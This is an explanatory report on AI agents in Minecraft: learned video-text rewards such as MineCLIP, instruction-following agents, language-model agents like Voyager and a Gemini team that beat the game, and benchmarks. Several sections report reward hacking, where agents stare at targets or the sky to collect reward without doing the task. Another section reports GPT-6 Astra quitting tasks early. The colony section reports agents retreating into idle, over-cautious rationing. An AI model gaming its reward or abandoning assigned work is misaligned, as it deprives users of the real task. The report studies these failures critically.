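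The creative tasks came from three sources. The team wrote 216 of them, such as building a haunted house with a zombie inside. Another 1,042 came from YouTube tutorials. A person skimmed the titles, threw out unsuitable videos, and wrote short task descriptions from the rest. Given some examples, the language model GPT-3 produced the remaining 302, including building a replica of the Eiffel Tower from iron blocks.

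Nobody checked that an agent could do all of these tasks. According to *MCU*, many repeat other tasks or are impossible even for people. Tasks 699 and 1236 are both to build a Nether portal, and another is to build a life-sized replica of "your house", which an agent doesn't have. *MCU* also counts a working calculator as unsolvable, but players have built calculators in Minecraft.

GPT-3 also wrote step-by-step hints for many tasks, but some of the hints are wrong. Its hints for the playthrough place the dragon in the Nether instead of the End. The playthrough is limited to 115,200 steps, based on an estimate that people need about eight hours to finish it. Fan and colleagues didn't include this task in their experiments. One team of language-model agents has since finished the game, according to *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*.

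### Thirty-three years of video

MineDojo (2022) also includes a *knowledge base* about Minecraft, with more than 730,000 narrated YouTube videos, about 7,000 wiki pages, and more than 340,000 Reddit posts with 6.6 million comments. The videos total about 300,000 hours, and their transcripts contain 2.2 billion words.

Fan and colleagues used only the videos in their experiments. They suggested that the wiki's recipes could help an agent plan, and that language models could learn from the Reddit discussions.

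OpenAI's Video PreTraining (VPT), from the same year, had to infer which keys the players in such videos pressed. MineDojo used the narration instead. If a player says "now I'm going to shear this sheep" while doing it, the video pairs those words with footage of the action, even though it doesn't record the keypresses.

### How does MineCLIP match a video to a sentence?

MineCLIP is based on CLIP, an OpenAI network that learned to match ordinary images with their captions. Fan and colleagues adapted it to Minecraft videos as follows:

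1. They searched the transcripts for the names of Minecraft creatures, blocks and items, and kept 640,000 passages that contained them.
2. For each passage, they picked a random moment while the player was speaking and cut out 8 to 16 seconds of video around it.
3. One part of the network turned 16 frames from the clip into a list of numbers v. Another part turned the passage into a list t of the same length.
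4. Training made v and t similar when the clip and the passage belonged together, and dissimilar when they didn't.

These clips add up to at most 2,800 hours, or about 1% of the collected video.

The fourth step is called contrastive training, because the network learns by comparing each correct pair with many wrong ones. Jiang, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft*, write out the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. For clip i and its own passage i in a batch of pairs, it is

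−log [exp(vᵢ·tᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(vᵢ·tⱼ/τ)] − log [exp(vᵢ·tᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ·tᵢ/τ)]

The product vᵢ·tⱼ measures how similar clip i is to passage j, and τ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the probabilities. The first fraction is the probability the network assigns to the correct passage for the clip, and the second is the probability it assigns to the correct clip for the passage. In a batch of 64 pairs, a network that assigns equal probability to every option gives each correct match 1/64, so each half of the loss is log 64, or about 4.2. The loss is zero if the network gives each correct match a probability of 1.

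This method needs no labels beyond the transcripts, but it relies on players describing what is on the screen, and they often talk about something else.

### From similarity to reward

To reward an agent for shearing a sheep, MineCLIP compares its latest 16 frames with "shear a sheep" and with several descriptions of other tasks, called negative prompts. It turns the similarities into probabilities that add up to 1. If P is the probability of the correct description and N is the number of descriptions, the reward at each step is

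r = max(P − 1/N, 0)

An even guess would give P = 1/N, so the agent earns something only when its view matches the task better than chance.

Suppose there are four descriptions, and the similarities, already divided by τ, are as follows. The numbers are invented.

| What the agent sees | Shear a sheep | Hunt a sheep | Milk a cow | Hunt a cow | P | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some trees | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0 |
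| A sheep straight ahead | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Shears cutting the wool | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.74 | 0.49 |

In the second row, for example, P is exp(1.5) divided by the sum of exp(1.5), exp(1.4), exp(0.5) and exp(0.3), which is 0.39. Subtracting 1/4 leaves 0.14.

The reward rises as the agent finds a sheep and uses the shears, so it can guide the agent long before it collects any wool. But without a bonus for finishing, the agent would get more reward by standing in front of the sheep than by shearing it. Standing there for 100 steps earns about 14 points, while shearing earns about 8 if the action stays in view for 16 steps.

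The choice of negative prompts also affects the reward. Without "hunt a sheep" in the list, the reward for looking at the sheep would rise from 0.14 to 0.27, because no other description would mention sheep. *RL-GPT* (2024), a later system that used MineCLIP, had 31 negative prompts, so it subtracted 1/32.

Fan and colleagues saw agents stare in practice. When the target didn't move, as with a Nether portal, an agent could learn to look at it without going any closer. For these tasks they rewarded the change in probability instead:

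rₜ = Pₜ − Pₜ₋₁

Staring at the target no longer earns any reward, because P stays the same. If later rewards aren't discounted, the total reward for an attempt is the final P minus the initial P. An agent can't collect more by repeatedly looking away and back, but it can do well by ending the attempt with a good view of the target.

This formula failed on the animal tasks. Agents hunted a cow in 83.5% of attempts with the original formula and never with the new one. They also never succeeded when the team used P as the reward without subtracting 1/N. With MineCLIP, people did not have to write a separate reward for each task, but they still had to choose the right formula for the type of task.

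### Did agents learn from it?

Fan and colleagues tested MineCLIP on 12 short tasks. They trained one agent for each group of four tasks, using reinforcement learning and having the agent imitate its own best attempts. The agents could move, look around, attack and use items, and none of the tasks required crafting.

For the eight programmatic tasks, the team also wrote rewards by hand using information from inside the game. For milking a cow, the agent earned 10 points for each block by which it beat its closest approach so far, and 200 points for the milk. These are the average success rates over three training runs:

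| Task | MineCLIP reward | Hand-written reward | Reward for success only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5% | 62.8% | 0.0% |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5% | 48.3% | 0.3% |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1% | 52.3% | 0.0% |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1% | 41.9% | 0.3% |
| Fight a spider | 80.5% | 87.5% | 47.8% |
| Fight a zombie | 47.3% | 49.8% | 8.8% |
| Fight a zombie pigman | 1.6% | 13.6% | 0.0% |
| Fight an enderman | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

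The agents in the MineCLIP column also received a reward for completing the task. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) stresses this difference from its own agents, which trained without any such information. Still, the last column shows that the reward for success was nearly useless by itself on the animal tasks, so MineCLIP's guidance made a large difference. Agents guided by unmodified CLIP did worse than those with no guidance and failed all eight tasks, probably because Minecraft's blocky animals look so unlike real ones.

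Agents trained with MineCLIP averaged 37% success over the eight tasks, compared with 45% for those trained with hand-written rewards. Fan and colleagues call MineCLIP competitive because a statistical test found no significant difference, but this overstates the evidence. With so few tasks and such variable results, the test could easily have missed a real difference. The success rates for milking a cow, for instance, had a standard deviation of 37 percentage points between training runs.

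The agents also coped with some changes of scenery. In new combinations of terrain, weather and lighting, their success rate stayed at about 65% for milking a cow but fell from 83.5% to 55.9% for hunting one. The milking success rate of comparison agents that used CLIP's image network fell from 90% to 29%. However, the team had trained the comparison agents by imitation, so the image network may not explain the whole difference.

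Agents did much worse on instructions they had not trained on. When Fan and colleagues asked an agent trained on all 12 tasks to hunt a pig, it succeeded in only 1.3% of attempts, although it could already hunt cows. MineCLIP can score attempts at a new instruction immediately, but the agent still needs practice to carry it out. Some further training with the MineCLIP reward raised the success rate to 46%, while a new agent with the same amount of training never succeeded.

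### Can MineCLIP judge creative tasks?

The other four tasks were to find a Nether portal, find an ocean, dig a hole and lay carpets in a house. Fan and colleagues call these creative tasks, but they aren't hard to specify in the way that building a village house is. For example, a program could easily detect a new hole. The team classed finding an ocean as creative because the simulator doesn't give the locations of oceans, and searching the whole world for them would take too long.

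MineCLIP supplied the only reward for these tasks and was also used to measure whether the agent had succeeded. By this measure, the success rates were 92% for digging and 98% for laying carpets, but only 37% for the portal and 33% for the ocean. The test is circular because an agent that learned to earn the reward without doing the task would also be counted as successful.

To check the judge, people collected 100 successful and 100 failed attempts at each task. MineCLIP's verdicts agreed almost perfectly with theirs, with F1 scores between 97% and 100%. The team then tried harder tasks, using 50 YouTube clips for each:

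| Task | Agreement with people (F1) |
|---|---|
| Ride a minecart | 95.9% |
| Build a fence | 91.4% |
| Build a swimming pool | 85.0% |
| Build a farm | 78.7% |
| Build a house | 63.7% |

The house had the lowest score, and a simpler version of MineCLIP that ignored frame order scored only 37.4%. Recognising house building in YouTube clips is also easier than judging an agent's house, because the clips resemble MineCLIP's training data and the players in them aren't trying to earn MineCLIP's reward.

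*MCU* later tested whether MineCLIP could pick the better of two attempts. MineCLIP's F1 score was 73% for mining, 45% for building and 0% for exploration. Fan and colleagues had compared clear successes with failures, which is easier than comparing two imperfect attempts. Researchers soon began using general vision-language models to judge buildings. In *Creative Agents* (2023), GPT-4V compared pairs of buildings that agents had made from written instructions, and people also judged them as a check.

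### Looking at the sky instead of the chicken

Jiang and colleagues used the released MineCLIP model to train an agent to hunt chickens. The agent tended to keep looking at the sky and never caught one, so it never received the additional reward for success. They concluded that looking at the sky earned a high reward, and blamed badly matched videos and transcripts.

They also found that MineCLIP gave a similarly high reward whenever the target was visible, whether or not the agent was making progress. This matters most in hunting, where the animal runs away and the agent has to keep chasing it.

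Jiang and colleagues therefore made two changes. They produced better transcripts and kept the clips that matched them most closely. Then they trained a new model, CLIP4MC, to give higher scores when the target looked larger. If the target took up little of the picture, they sometimes swapped the correct clip for an unrelated one during training. The smaller the target, the more often they did this, up to half the time. The average success rates over four training runs were:

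| Task | Released MineCLIP | MineCLIP trained on better data | CLIP4MC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt a cow | 11.6% | 17.3% | 39.8% |
| Hunt a sheep | 28.5% | 33.0% | 45.9% |
| Hunt a pig | 1.5% | 14.1% | 30.6% |
| Hunt a chicken | 0.0% | 15.3% | 26.1% |
| Milk a cow | 84.1% | 84.4% | 84.5% |

Agents trained with CLIP4MC hunt better because an animal that looks larger on screen is usually closer, and hunting mostly requires getting close. But size is another proxy that people chose for a particular kind of task. It would help little with building a house, where the builder has to step back to see whether the roof is straight.

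*Visual Grounding for Object-Level Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) takes a similar approach, with a reward that focuses on the target object. This reward tracked the agent's distance from the target more closely than MineCLIP's did. Agents trained with it were better at milking cows and shearing sheep, but no better at chopping trees.

Agents can also lose reward for moving in ways that people don't. Early in training, Fan and colleagues' agents jerked the camera around, which produced video unlike the smooth play on YouTube and made MineCLIP's scores much less reliable, so the team added a penalty for abrupt changes in behaviour.

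### What fits into 16 frames?

MineCLIP uses several frames because one is often not enough to tell whether the agent has done what the instruction asked. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of sheep shearing, which can be hard to judge even from two consecutive frames.

But at one frame per tick, 16 frames cover only 0.8 seconds. People took about six and a half minutes to build a house in the BASALT recordings, so MineCLIP's input would cover about 0.2% of the work at a time. If an agent took apart a villager's house to build a handsome wall, MineCLIP couldn't connect the wall with the earlier damage. Fan and colleagues suggested giving MineCLIP the steps of a long task one after another, but they didn't test this. That would help an agent build the walls before the roof, but MineCLIP would still score only the latest frames.

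The agent's frames are also closer together in time than those in training, where 16 frames covered 8 to 16 seconds. The same movement therefore takes up many more frames in the agent's video than in a training clip.

Newer models give better rewards for short tasks. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-AR3L*, asked a general vision-language model which of two images from the agent's play was closer to the written goal. They used the answers to train two smaller networks. One scores the current image, and the other gives +1, −1 or 0 depending on whether the agent has made progress since an earlier image. Their tests included four MineDojo tasks:

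| Task | MineCLIP | *VLM-AR3L* | Reward for success only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight a spider | 11% | 85% | 84% |
| Milk a cow | 31% | 95% | 37% |
| Shear a sheep | 20% | 70% | 47% |
| Hunt a cow | 9% | 52% | 15% |

Here MineCLIP did worse on every task than a plain reward for success. It also picked the better image only 39% to 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Gemini 2.0 Flash, by then an old model, was right 76% to 82% of the time. Comparing single images may have put MineCLIP at a disadvantage, because it was designed for short clips. Each success rate comes from only 15 attempts.

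Agents trained with MineCLIP milked cows in 31% of attempts in this study, 65% in Fan and colleagues' study and 84% in Jiang and colleagues'. The set-ups differed, but a reward whose results vary this much needs testing on each new task, so not having to write one is less of an advantage. Chen and colleagues give building a shelter as an example of a goal that needs a learned reward, but a program can check the outcome of all four of their Minecraft tasks.

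### STEVE-1: from a reward to an instruction

MineCLIP also has a use that doesn't involve rewards. *STEVE-1* (Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues, 2023) combined it with OpenAI's VPT policy, which could already play Minecraft but didn't follow instructions well. The resulting agent responds to short written commands with mouse and keyboard actions.

The team had plenty of recorded play but few recordings labelled with instructions. They made their own labels by treating whatever happened later in a recording as the goal:

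1. Pick a random moment in a recording, such as a player digging up dirt.
2. Use MineCLIP to turn the 16 frames leading up to it into a list of numbers z, which represents the goal.
3. Train the policy to predict the player's earlier actions from what the player saw and z.
4. Pick a later moment as the next goal, and continue through the recording.

This taught the policy which actions lead to which scenes. It trained on about a month of play, partly from OpenAI's contractors and partly from VPT agents.

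In STEVE-1, a separate network translates written commands into goals of the same kind. To train it, the team matched 2,000 short instructions with video clips by hand, then used GPT-3.5 and MineCLIP to produce more examples. The computing for STEVE-1 cost $60, about 1% of what was spent on the VPT policy it started from.

The agent still tended to ignore its instructions and do whatever VPT would normally do. Lifshitz and colleagues solved this with a technique from image generators. At each step, the policy scores every action twice, once with the goal and once without it, and combines the two:

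final score = (1 + λ) · score with goal − λ · score without goal

Suppose the goal raises the score for attacking from 1.0 to 1.2, while the score for walking stays at 1.0. Normally the agent would be 1.2 times as likely to attack as to walk. With λ = 6, the score for attacking becomes 7 × 1.2 − 6 × 1.0 = 2.4, which makes attacking about four times as likely as walking. The agent did best with λ between 5 and 7, collecting 15 times as much wood as with λ = 0.

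Given the right commands, STEVE-1 collected 75 times as much dirt and 4.9 times as much wood as VPT did without instructions. It collected about nine blocks of dirt on average when told to "get dirt", but 27 when given a longer command that repeated the request in several ways.

Lifshitz and colleagues say the agent robustly completed 12 of 13 early-game tasks. For some of these, they measured success by using MineCLIP to compare the agent's video with the goal, so MineCLIP was again part of both the agent and the test. The counts of dirt and wood don't have this problem because they come from the game.

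STEVE-1 learned by copying recorded actions instead of maximising a score, so it had less incentive than the earlier agents to exploit MineCLIP's mistakes. But it needs help with tasks that take several steps. It almost never succeeded when asked directly to build a tower or make planks. When the team first told it to gather the materials and then switched to the final command, it built the tower in 50% of attempts and made the planks in 70%. *MCU*'s automatic judge later gave it 0.95 out of 1 for finding a forest, but only 0.05 for making a waterfall.

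A goal made from a short clip also includes unintended details. The team's clip of a tower happened to show one made of logs. After enough training, the agent sometimes collected logs before building a small tower, and Lifshitz and colleagues think it was copying the material in the clip. That hardly matters for a tower. For a village house, though, the agent would have to know that the wood should match the neighbouring houses and that the number of windows is up to the builder. A 16-frame clip shows both the wood and the windows, but the agent couldn't tell from it which detail is required and which is optional.

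## What can language-model agents do in Minecraft in 2026?

STEVE-1 could collect wood or stack a small tower, but people had to break longer tasks into steps for it. Since 2023 researchers have used language models to choose the steps, and often to write the code that carries them out. In October 2026 four such agents killed the Ender Dragon, but they read the game's state as text. Language-model agents that have to look at the screen and use a keyboard and mouse rarely get far beyond stone tools.

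### Voyager: writing programs instead of pressing keys

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, connected OpenAI's GPT-4 to the game through the Mineflayer library. They didn't train GPT-4 any further. Their agent repeats four steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the character's position, health, inventory and surroundings, along with a list of past successes and failures. It then proposes the next task. Its standing instruction is to discover "as many diverse things as possible".
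2. GPT-4 writes a JavaScript program for the task. To help, it receives the five most relevant programs from earlier tasks.
3. The program runs. GPT-4 gets back any coding errors and messages from the game, such as a note that a recipe needs two more planks.
4. A second copy of GPT-4 checks whether the task succeeded. If it did, the program joins a library of skills. If not, GPT-4 revises the program, and after four failed rounds the agent tries a different task.

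One program can control the character for many seconds, so the language model doesn't have to choose an action at every tick. New programs can also reuse old ones.

Within 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the general-purpose language-model methods the team adapted for comparison. It made iron tools in all three runs and diamond tools in one. Replacing Voyager's self-chosen tasks with random ones cut the number of items by 93%, because many tasks came up before the agent was ready for them. Removing the check in step 4 cut the number by 73%.

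Voyager chose its own goals, and any new item counted as progress, so it didn't have to work out what a person wanted. GPT-4 still sometimes proposed crafting a copper sword, which didn't exist in the game, and the check for whether a task had succeeded could fail to recognize spider string as evidence that a spider had been killed.

Building a house and a Nether portal required human help. The available version of GPT-4 couldn't see images, so people looked at the structures and described what was wrong, or divided the work into smaller steps. Wang and colleagues published pictures of both but didn't measure their quality.

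### Do saved skills help in a new world?

Wang and colleagues also moved Voyager to a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four unfamiliar tasks, including making a compass and a diamond pickaxe. With its library, Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts and averaged 18 to 21 rounds of prompting, depending on the task. Without the library, it still succeeded in 11 but averaged 26 to 36 rounds.

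Song and colleagues looked for the same benefit in their MC-EvoBench benchmark, with stricter controls. Before the final test, their agent gained experience on related tasks, on unrelated tasks or on related tasks in a shuffled order. A fourth group had no earlier experience. The table gives the average share of stages completed in the new world:

| Final test | No experience | Related | Unrelated | Related, shuffled |
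|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting with another kind of wood | 40% | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| Making a different wooden tool | 32% | 20% | 16% | 24% |
| Making a different stone tool | 15% | 5% | 2.5% | 7.5% |

Related experience never raised the share of stages completed, and it lowered the share on both tool tests. But each figure comes from only five runs, and the differences between related experience and the two controls could all be due to chance.

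This is weak evidence against Voyager's result because the agents in MC-EvoBench were old and couldn't reliably collect wood, so they had little chance to show what they remembered about stone tools. On the benchmark's main tasks, the best agent completed 8.4% of the stages, and most runs ended before the agent had made sticks.

### Four agents against the dragon

Google DeepMind tried a much longer task with less built-in guidance. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* describes four copies of a general-purpose coding agent playing in a newly generated world, each controlling one player through Mineflayer. Apart from a note about teamwork, the agents received one paragraph about the game, which made defeating the Ender Dragon "the only criterion" and permitted any means within the rules of survival mode. The researchers gave them no route, roles or library of skills, but told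 them, as for any task, to check their results, keep shared notes and report honestly.

Each agent wrote a short program, ran it, read the text that came back and wrote another. A typical program ran for about half a minute. The run went like this:

| Hours and minutes | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:10 | One agent proposes a division of labour in the game's chat, and another answers with a different plan |
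| 1:42 | The team lights a Nether portal |
| About 5:30 | A shared chest holds 15 ender pearls |
| 10:46 | One agent works out where the stronghold is |
| 13:17 | The team opens the portal to the End |
| About 21:00 | One agent realises that crystals keep healing the dragon |
| 26:35 | The team destroys the last of the ten crystals |
| 27:14 | The dragon dies |

To collect ender pearls, three of the agents built shelters with ceilings two blocks high. An enderman teleports towards any player who looks at it, but it is nearly three blocks tall, so it can't fit inside.

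They found the stronghold with some geometry. Two eyes of ender thrown from different places fly along two lines that cross near it. If P₁ and P₂ are the starting points on the map, and u₁ and u₂ are the directions of flight, the crossing is where

P₁ + t₁u₁ = P₂ + t₂u₂

and t₁ and t₂ are the distances from the two starting points. An agent called janesick measured each eye's position every 50 milliseconds and wrote a program to solve this. The first throw started at (17.5, −164.5) and went in the direction (0.324, −0.946). Following that line for about 1,280 blocks gave a crossing at (432, −1376), only 43 blocks from the portal room.

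Other parts went badly. Bringing blaze powder home took more than six hours, partly because janesick burned to death while carrying twelve portions of it. Later an agent drowned carrying all twelve eyes of ender, which a teammate recovered two and a half minutes before the game would have deleted them.

The dragon took nearly 14 hours, about half the run, and killed the agents 69 times. Experienced players know that the crystals heal it, and Gemini had learned a great deal about Minecraft in training, but the agents spent more than seven hours in the End before they climbed stacks of dirt beside the pillars and punched the crystals.

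In total, the agents wrote 2,783 programs, 22% of which ended in an error, and died 605 times, about once every 2.7 minutes. The median person takes 45 hours to finish the game. The team took 27 hours, but its four players' combined playing time was 109 hours. The model usage would have cost about $520 at introductory prices.

### How much help did the agents have?

Google DeepMind's researchers list several limits. They set the game to Easy, so monsters did less damage and hunger couldn't kill anyone. Mineflayer provided information human players can't see, namely the locations of blocks hidden behind solid rock and the dragon's internal state, and an add-on planned walking routes. The model had also learned about Minecraft and Mineflayer in training. This was a single run, so the team's success rate is unknown.

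The agents could also search the web. None of their programs or messages referred to a web page, so they probably did not look up a guide.

Two community projects had already reported killing the dragon, but with more help. One gave Claude Opus 5 37 high-level Minecraft tools, and the other used a known speedrunning world on Peaceful difficulty. The DeepMind team's agents killed the dragon in a random world, using programs they wrote themselves.

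### The same goal with a screen and keyboard

A month later, Xie and colleagues used their LiveCraft benchmark to test how much such help matters. Its default set has 29 tasks. Eight are stages on the way to the dragon, and the agent starts each with the equipment it needs. Another is a ten-hour attempt at the whole game, starting with nothing. The other 20 are player-made maps, such as mazes and obstacle courses.

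In the main setting, the agents saw screenshots and used a keyboard and mouse while the game kept running. None of the four systems completed any of the 29 tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best on the survival stages, passing 30.3% of the checkpoints on average. All four made some progress with wood, shelter, stone tools and food, but none scored above 20 on the stages for iron tools, diamonds or Nether materials, and all scored zero on the dragon fight.

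Xie and colleagues then gave the same models two kinds of tools. The basic tools describe the surroundings in text and offer commands such as mining a block or crafting an item. They also keep a map and notes. The high-level tools, adapted from the community project that used Claude Opus 5, reveal hidden blocks and automate finding paths, collecting materials and even fighting the dragon. These are the average scores on the eight stages, with the game either running or paused while the model was thinking:

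| System | Screen, running | Screen, paused | Basic tools, running | Basic tools, paused | High-level tools, running | High-level tools, paused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30.3 | 38.4 | 51.2 | 81.0 | 98.9 | 94.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27.7 | 21.0 | 48.0 | 70.5 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 12.8 | 21.4 | 35.0 | 45.2 | 94.2 | 83.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.5 | 15.8 | 28.6 | 75.7 | 80.6 | 87.2 |

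With the high-level tools and the game running, GLM-5.3-Flash scored within five points of Claude Opus 5.5, although it had scored less than half as much with the screen. The high-level tools, which people had written for survival play, now supplied much of the skill. They were less useful on the player-made maps, where Claude's average rose from 10.8 with the screen to 28.4 with basic tools and only 39.6 with high-level ones.

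GPT-6 Astra scored low partly because it tended to stop early. It ended all 16 of its screen-based stage runs with most of the time left, while reporting that the goal was incomplete. On the whole-game task with basic tools, it stopped after half an hour and scored 7.9 when the game kept running between actions. When the game paused between actions, it used the full ten hours and scored 43.4.

Only one attempt at the whole game killed the dragon. Claude Opus 5.5 did it with high-level tools and a paused game. The task was to kill the dragon, but the benchmark didn't count it as solved because the model had missed three of the 76 checkpoints.

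The DeepMind run is consistent with these results. LiveCraft didn't test Gemini 4 Argon, and the model's team would also have run out of time, since it hadn't found the stronghold after ten hours. Comparisons within LiveCraft are better evidence about the interface because they keep the model the same.

### Is the difficulty speed, sight or control?

The basic tools change both what an agent observes and how it acts, so Xie and colleagues tested the two changes separately. They also tested the effect of the game's speed.

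Pausing the game while screen-based agents were thinking protected them from attack during that time, although each stage still had a real-time limit of two hours. Their death rate fell from 10.5 to 5.7 per hour of game time, but they still completed no stages. With the basic tools, pausing raised every system's score, and each completed at least two stages. Speed therefore seems to matter most once an agent can see and act reliably.

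For the other two tests, the game stayed paused. These are Claude Opus 5.5's average scores for each combination of observation and control:

| Observation | Keyboard and mouse | Tool commands |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | 38.4 | 32.6 |
| Text | 38.6 | 81.0 |

Switching Claude from screenshots to text and from a mouse to tool commands more than doubled its score, but making only one of these changes didn't help. An agent with screenshots and tool commands still has to find a tree in the picture and give its pixel coordinates. An agent with text and a mouse can read where the tree is, but has to turn the camera towards it.

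The pattern varied by model. GLM-5.3-Flash gained about 24 points from text alone and almost nothing more from the commands. Adding a short text readout of the character's state to the screenshots helped all four models and raised Claude's score to 55.8. Each system attempted each stage only once per setting, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

Memory may be another problem. With the game running, screen-based agents earned nearly two-thirds of their points in the first quarter of a run and few in the second half. Xie and colleagues suspect that the agents lose track of places they have seen, because they have no map or notes like those in the basic tools.

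These models can do well at some tasks even when they work from screenshots while the game keeps running. In *Mine Odyssey*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents navigate Minecraft copies of real places, including Buckingham Palace and part of Manhattan. GPT-6 Astra completed 85.6% of the 180 tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 73.9%. But there were no monsters, and the agents had a map showing their destinations. They could also write scripts that turned the camera by an exact angle or walked for an exact time. The agents had to recognise places and plan routes, but they needed much less of the quick, precise control that fighting and mining require.

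### "Build a thriving civilization"

Minecraft's server log records the dragon's death, so nobody has to judge whether the agents succeeded. Having a clear test of success also made the instructions easy to write. Telling agents to use "any means" is reasonable when the task is to kill a dragon, but it would be a poor instruction for building a house in somebody's village.

Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) describes an experiment with a much vaguer goal. The start-up investor and Olam Labs, which builds environments for testing groups of agents, put 50 GPT-6.1 Sol agents in a survival world for three hours and told them to "Build a thriving civilization."

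The agents stripped nearly all the trees near the starting point within 90 seconds. Ada, the agent listed first in their directory, became the leader, and others sent it requests for approval. Its early plan for the colony listed only six wheat plants as the starting crop for 50 players.

Of the run's 34 deaths, 22 happened during the first night. Dead agents respawned and lost only what they were carrying, but all the agents became much more cautious. They dropped ambitious projects and crowded into shelters. After the third night, Ada wrote that agents should "Idle in lit closed shelters until assigned short productive tasks."

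Food was scarce, so the agents set up a rationing system with a ledger, written rules, permits and appointed operators. One agent, Ines, approved requests for individual pieces of fish. According to 快科技's *50个AI代理在《我的世界》建文明* (2026), a Chinese news report, four agents took 11 minutes to choose who would spread bone meal, a fertiliser, on one wheat field.

The colony's 50 agents sent about 5,900 messages, or 39 per agent per hour, compared with about two per agent per hour in the dragon team. The dragon team died about 5.6 times per agent per hour, compared with 0.2 in the colony. Dying had little consequence in either experiment, and the dragon team kept taking risks. A definite target may have helped the dragon team, but the model, group size and tools also differed.

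The instruction didn't define "thriving", so it gave no test for failure, though 快科技 calls the colony a failure and most people would probably agree. Counting deaths would reward agents for sealing themselves in a cave, and counting stored food would reward them for not eating it. *Project Sid* (2024), an earlier attempt at a Minecraft civilisation, looked for signs such as specialised roles and collective rules, and found plenty of both among its 50 agents.

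The experiment also can't show whether the agents misunderstood the goal or were unable to achieve it. They may have understood what a thriving town is but been too hungry to build one. A group of 50 people under the same conditions would have been a useful comparison.

### Can an agent ask what the player means?

*MineNPC-Task* (Mohan Doss, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that works alongside a player. Unlike the colony, which had nobody to ask what "thriving" meant, this agent can ask questions. The Microsoft researchers collected requests from experienced players instead of inventing the tasks.

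The language model turns a player's request into a plan, usually of three to five subtasks. Each subtask has a list of details it needs, and if one is missing, the agent asks a single question before acting. In one of the researchers' examples, a player asks for a pickaxe from a storage site that holds several, and the agent replies, "Which pickaxe, iron or diamond?" The agent saves the answer to use for similar requests. It then writes a Mineflayer program, and a separate check uses evidence such as changes in the agent's inventory and position to determine whether the subtask succeeded.

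Eight players tried the system with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They made 44 requests, which the agent divided into 216 subtasks. It failed 71 of these subtasks, about a third. Faulty code was the most common cause the researchers list, with 24 cases. They attribute seven failures to misunderstood context and six to phrases such as "the block I'm looking at", which the agent couldn't connect to anything in the game world.

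Five of the eight players got a failed task to work by simplifying it, adding details or guiding the agent by hand. Players also learned to name tools and give coordinates in their requests. Some of the improvement therefore came from players learning to specify tasks to suit the agent. Several wanted the agent to remember corrections for longer.

Mohan Doss and colleagues didn't test a version that never asked questions, so their results don't show how much the questions helped. The agent also has to know which detail is missing before it can ask about it. That works for a pickaxe, which has to be made of a particular material. A request for a house that suits the village may have no obvious missing detail, so the agent would have to realise for itself that it doesn't know what the player means by "suits". Checking the inventory afterwards also wouldn't show whether the player liked the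 house.

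## Which lessons from Minecraft carry over to real-world deployment?

Minecraft research can be useful outside the game in two ways. Researchers can apply a method to other problems, even if the original agent could only play Minecraft. An agent can also learn something in the game that helps it elsewhere, such as how to find its way around. There is good evidence that one method, inferring people's actions from video, carries over to other problems. Evidence that skills carry over to robots is newer and comes from collections of many games, so Minecraft's own contribution is unknown.

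### Learning to use computers from video

OpenAI's Video PreTraining (VPT) project trained a network to work out from video which keys Minecraft players had pressed. Tutorials for office software pose the same problem, because they show the screen changing but include no record of the clicks.

In *Watch and Learn*, Song, Song and colleagues (2025) cite the OpenAI project as a precedent for their solution. They had a program browse live web pages and record about 600,000 actions, each with the screen before and after it. They used these to train a network that compares two consecutive screens and infers what the user did, such as clicking at a certain point or typing a word. They then ran it on tutorials for 69 applications and got 53,125 labelled sequences without paying anyone to label them. Another team had spent six months and over $32,000 labelling 22,000 tasks by hand.

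They tested the results on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop programs. Giving general-purpose models a few labelled sequences as examples raised success by up to 3 percentage points, and training open models on the sequences raised it by up to 11. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025), a similar project with 39,000 YouTube videos, raised success on a revised version of OSWorld from 9.3% to 15.8%. These models were weak by late-2026 standards, so the best current systems might gain less.

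Companies have since tried the method on a much larger scale. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes a model trained on part of an 11-million-hour collection of screen recordings, again using inferred actions. The company reports that the model can use design software and drive a real car.

Networks that infer actions existed before OpenAI's project, but the project showed that they could turn a huge collection of online video into training data. Computer use was an easy next application for the method because it involves the same screen, keyboard and mouse as the game.

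### From games to robots

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *D2E*, tested whether recordings of games can help train a robot. They recorded people playing 31 games, including Minecraft, Grand Theft Auto V and Stardew Valley, and used an action-inferring network to label another 1,055 hours of YouTube footage. They trained a small vision-language model to predict the players' actions, then trained it on robot demonstrations. A comparison model skipped the games. These are the success rates:

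| Test | No games | Recorded play | Recorded play and YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated arm (LIBERO) | 84.8% | 96.6% | 92.2% |
| Simulated arm (Meta-World) | 19.9% | 25.0% | 24.8% |
| Simulated navigation (CANVAS) | 75.3% | 75.3% | 83.3% |
| Real arm | 70% | 80% | 80% |

The real arm had to put a blue cube in a white box. Each version had 30 attempts, and the better one succeeded three more times, which could easily be chance. The gain on LIBERO is more convincing, but most of it came from the longest tasks, which make up a quarter of the benchmark. Success on those tasks rose from 54.2% to 93.6%.

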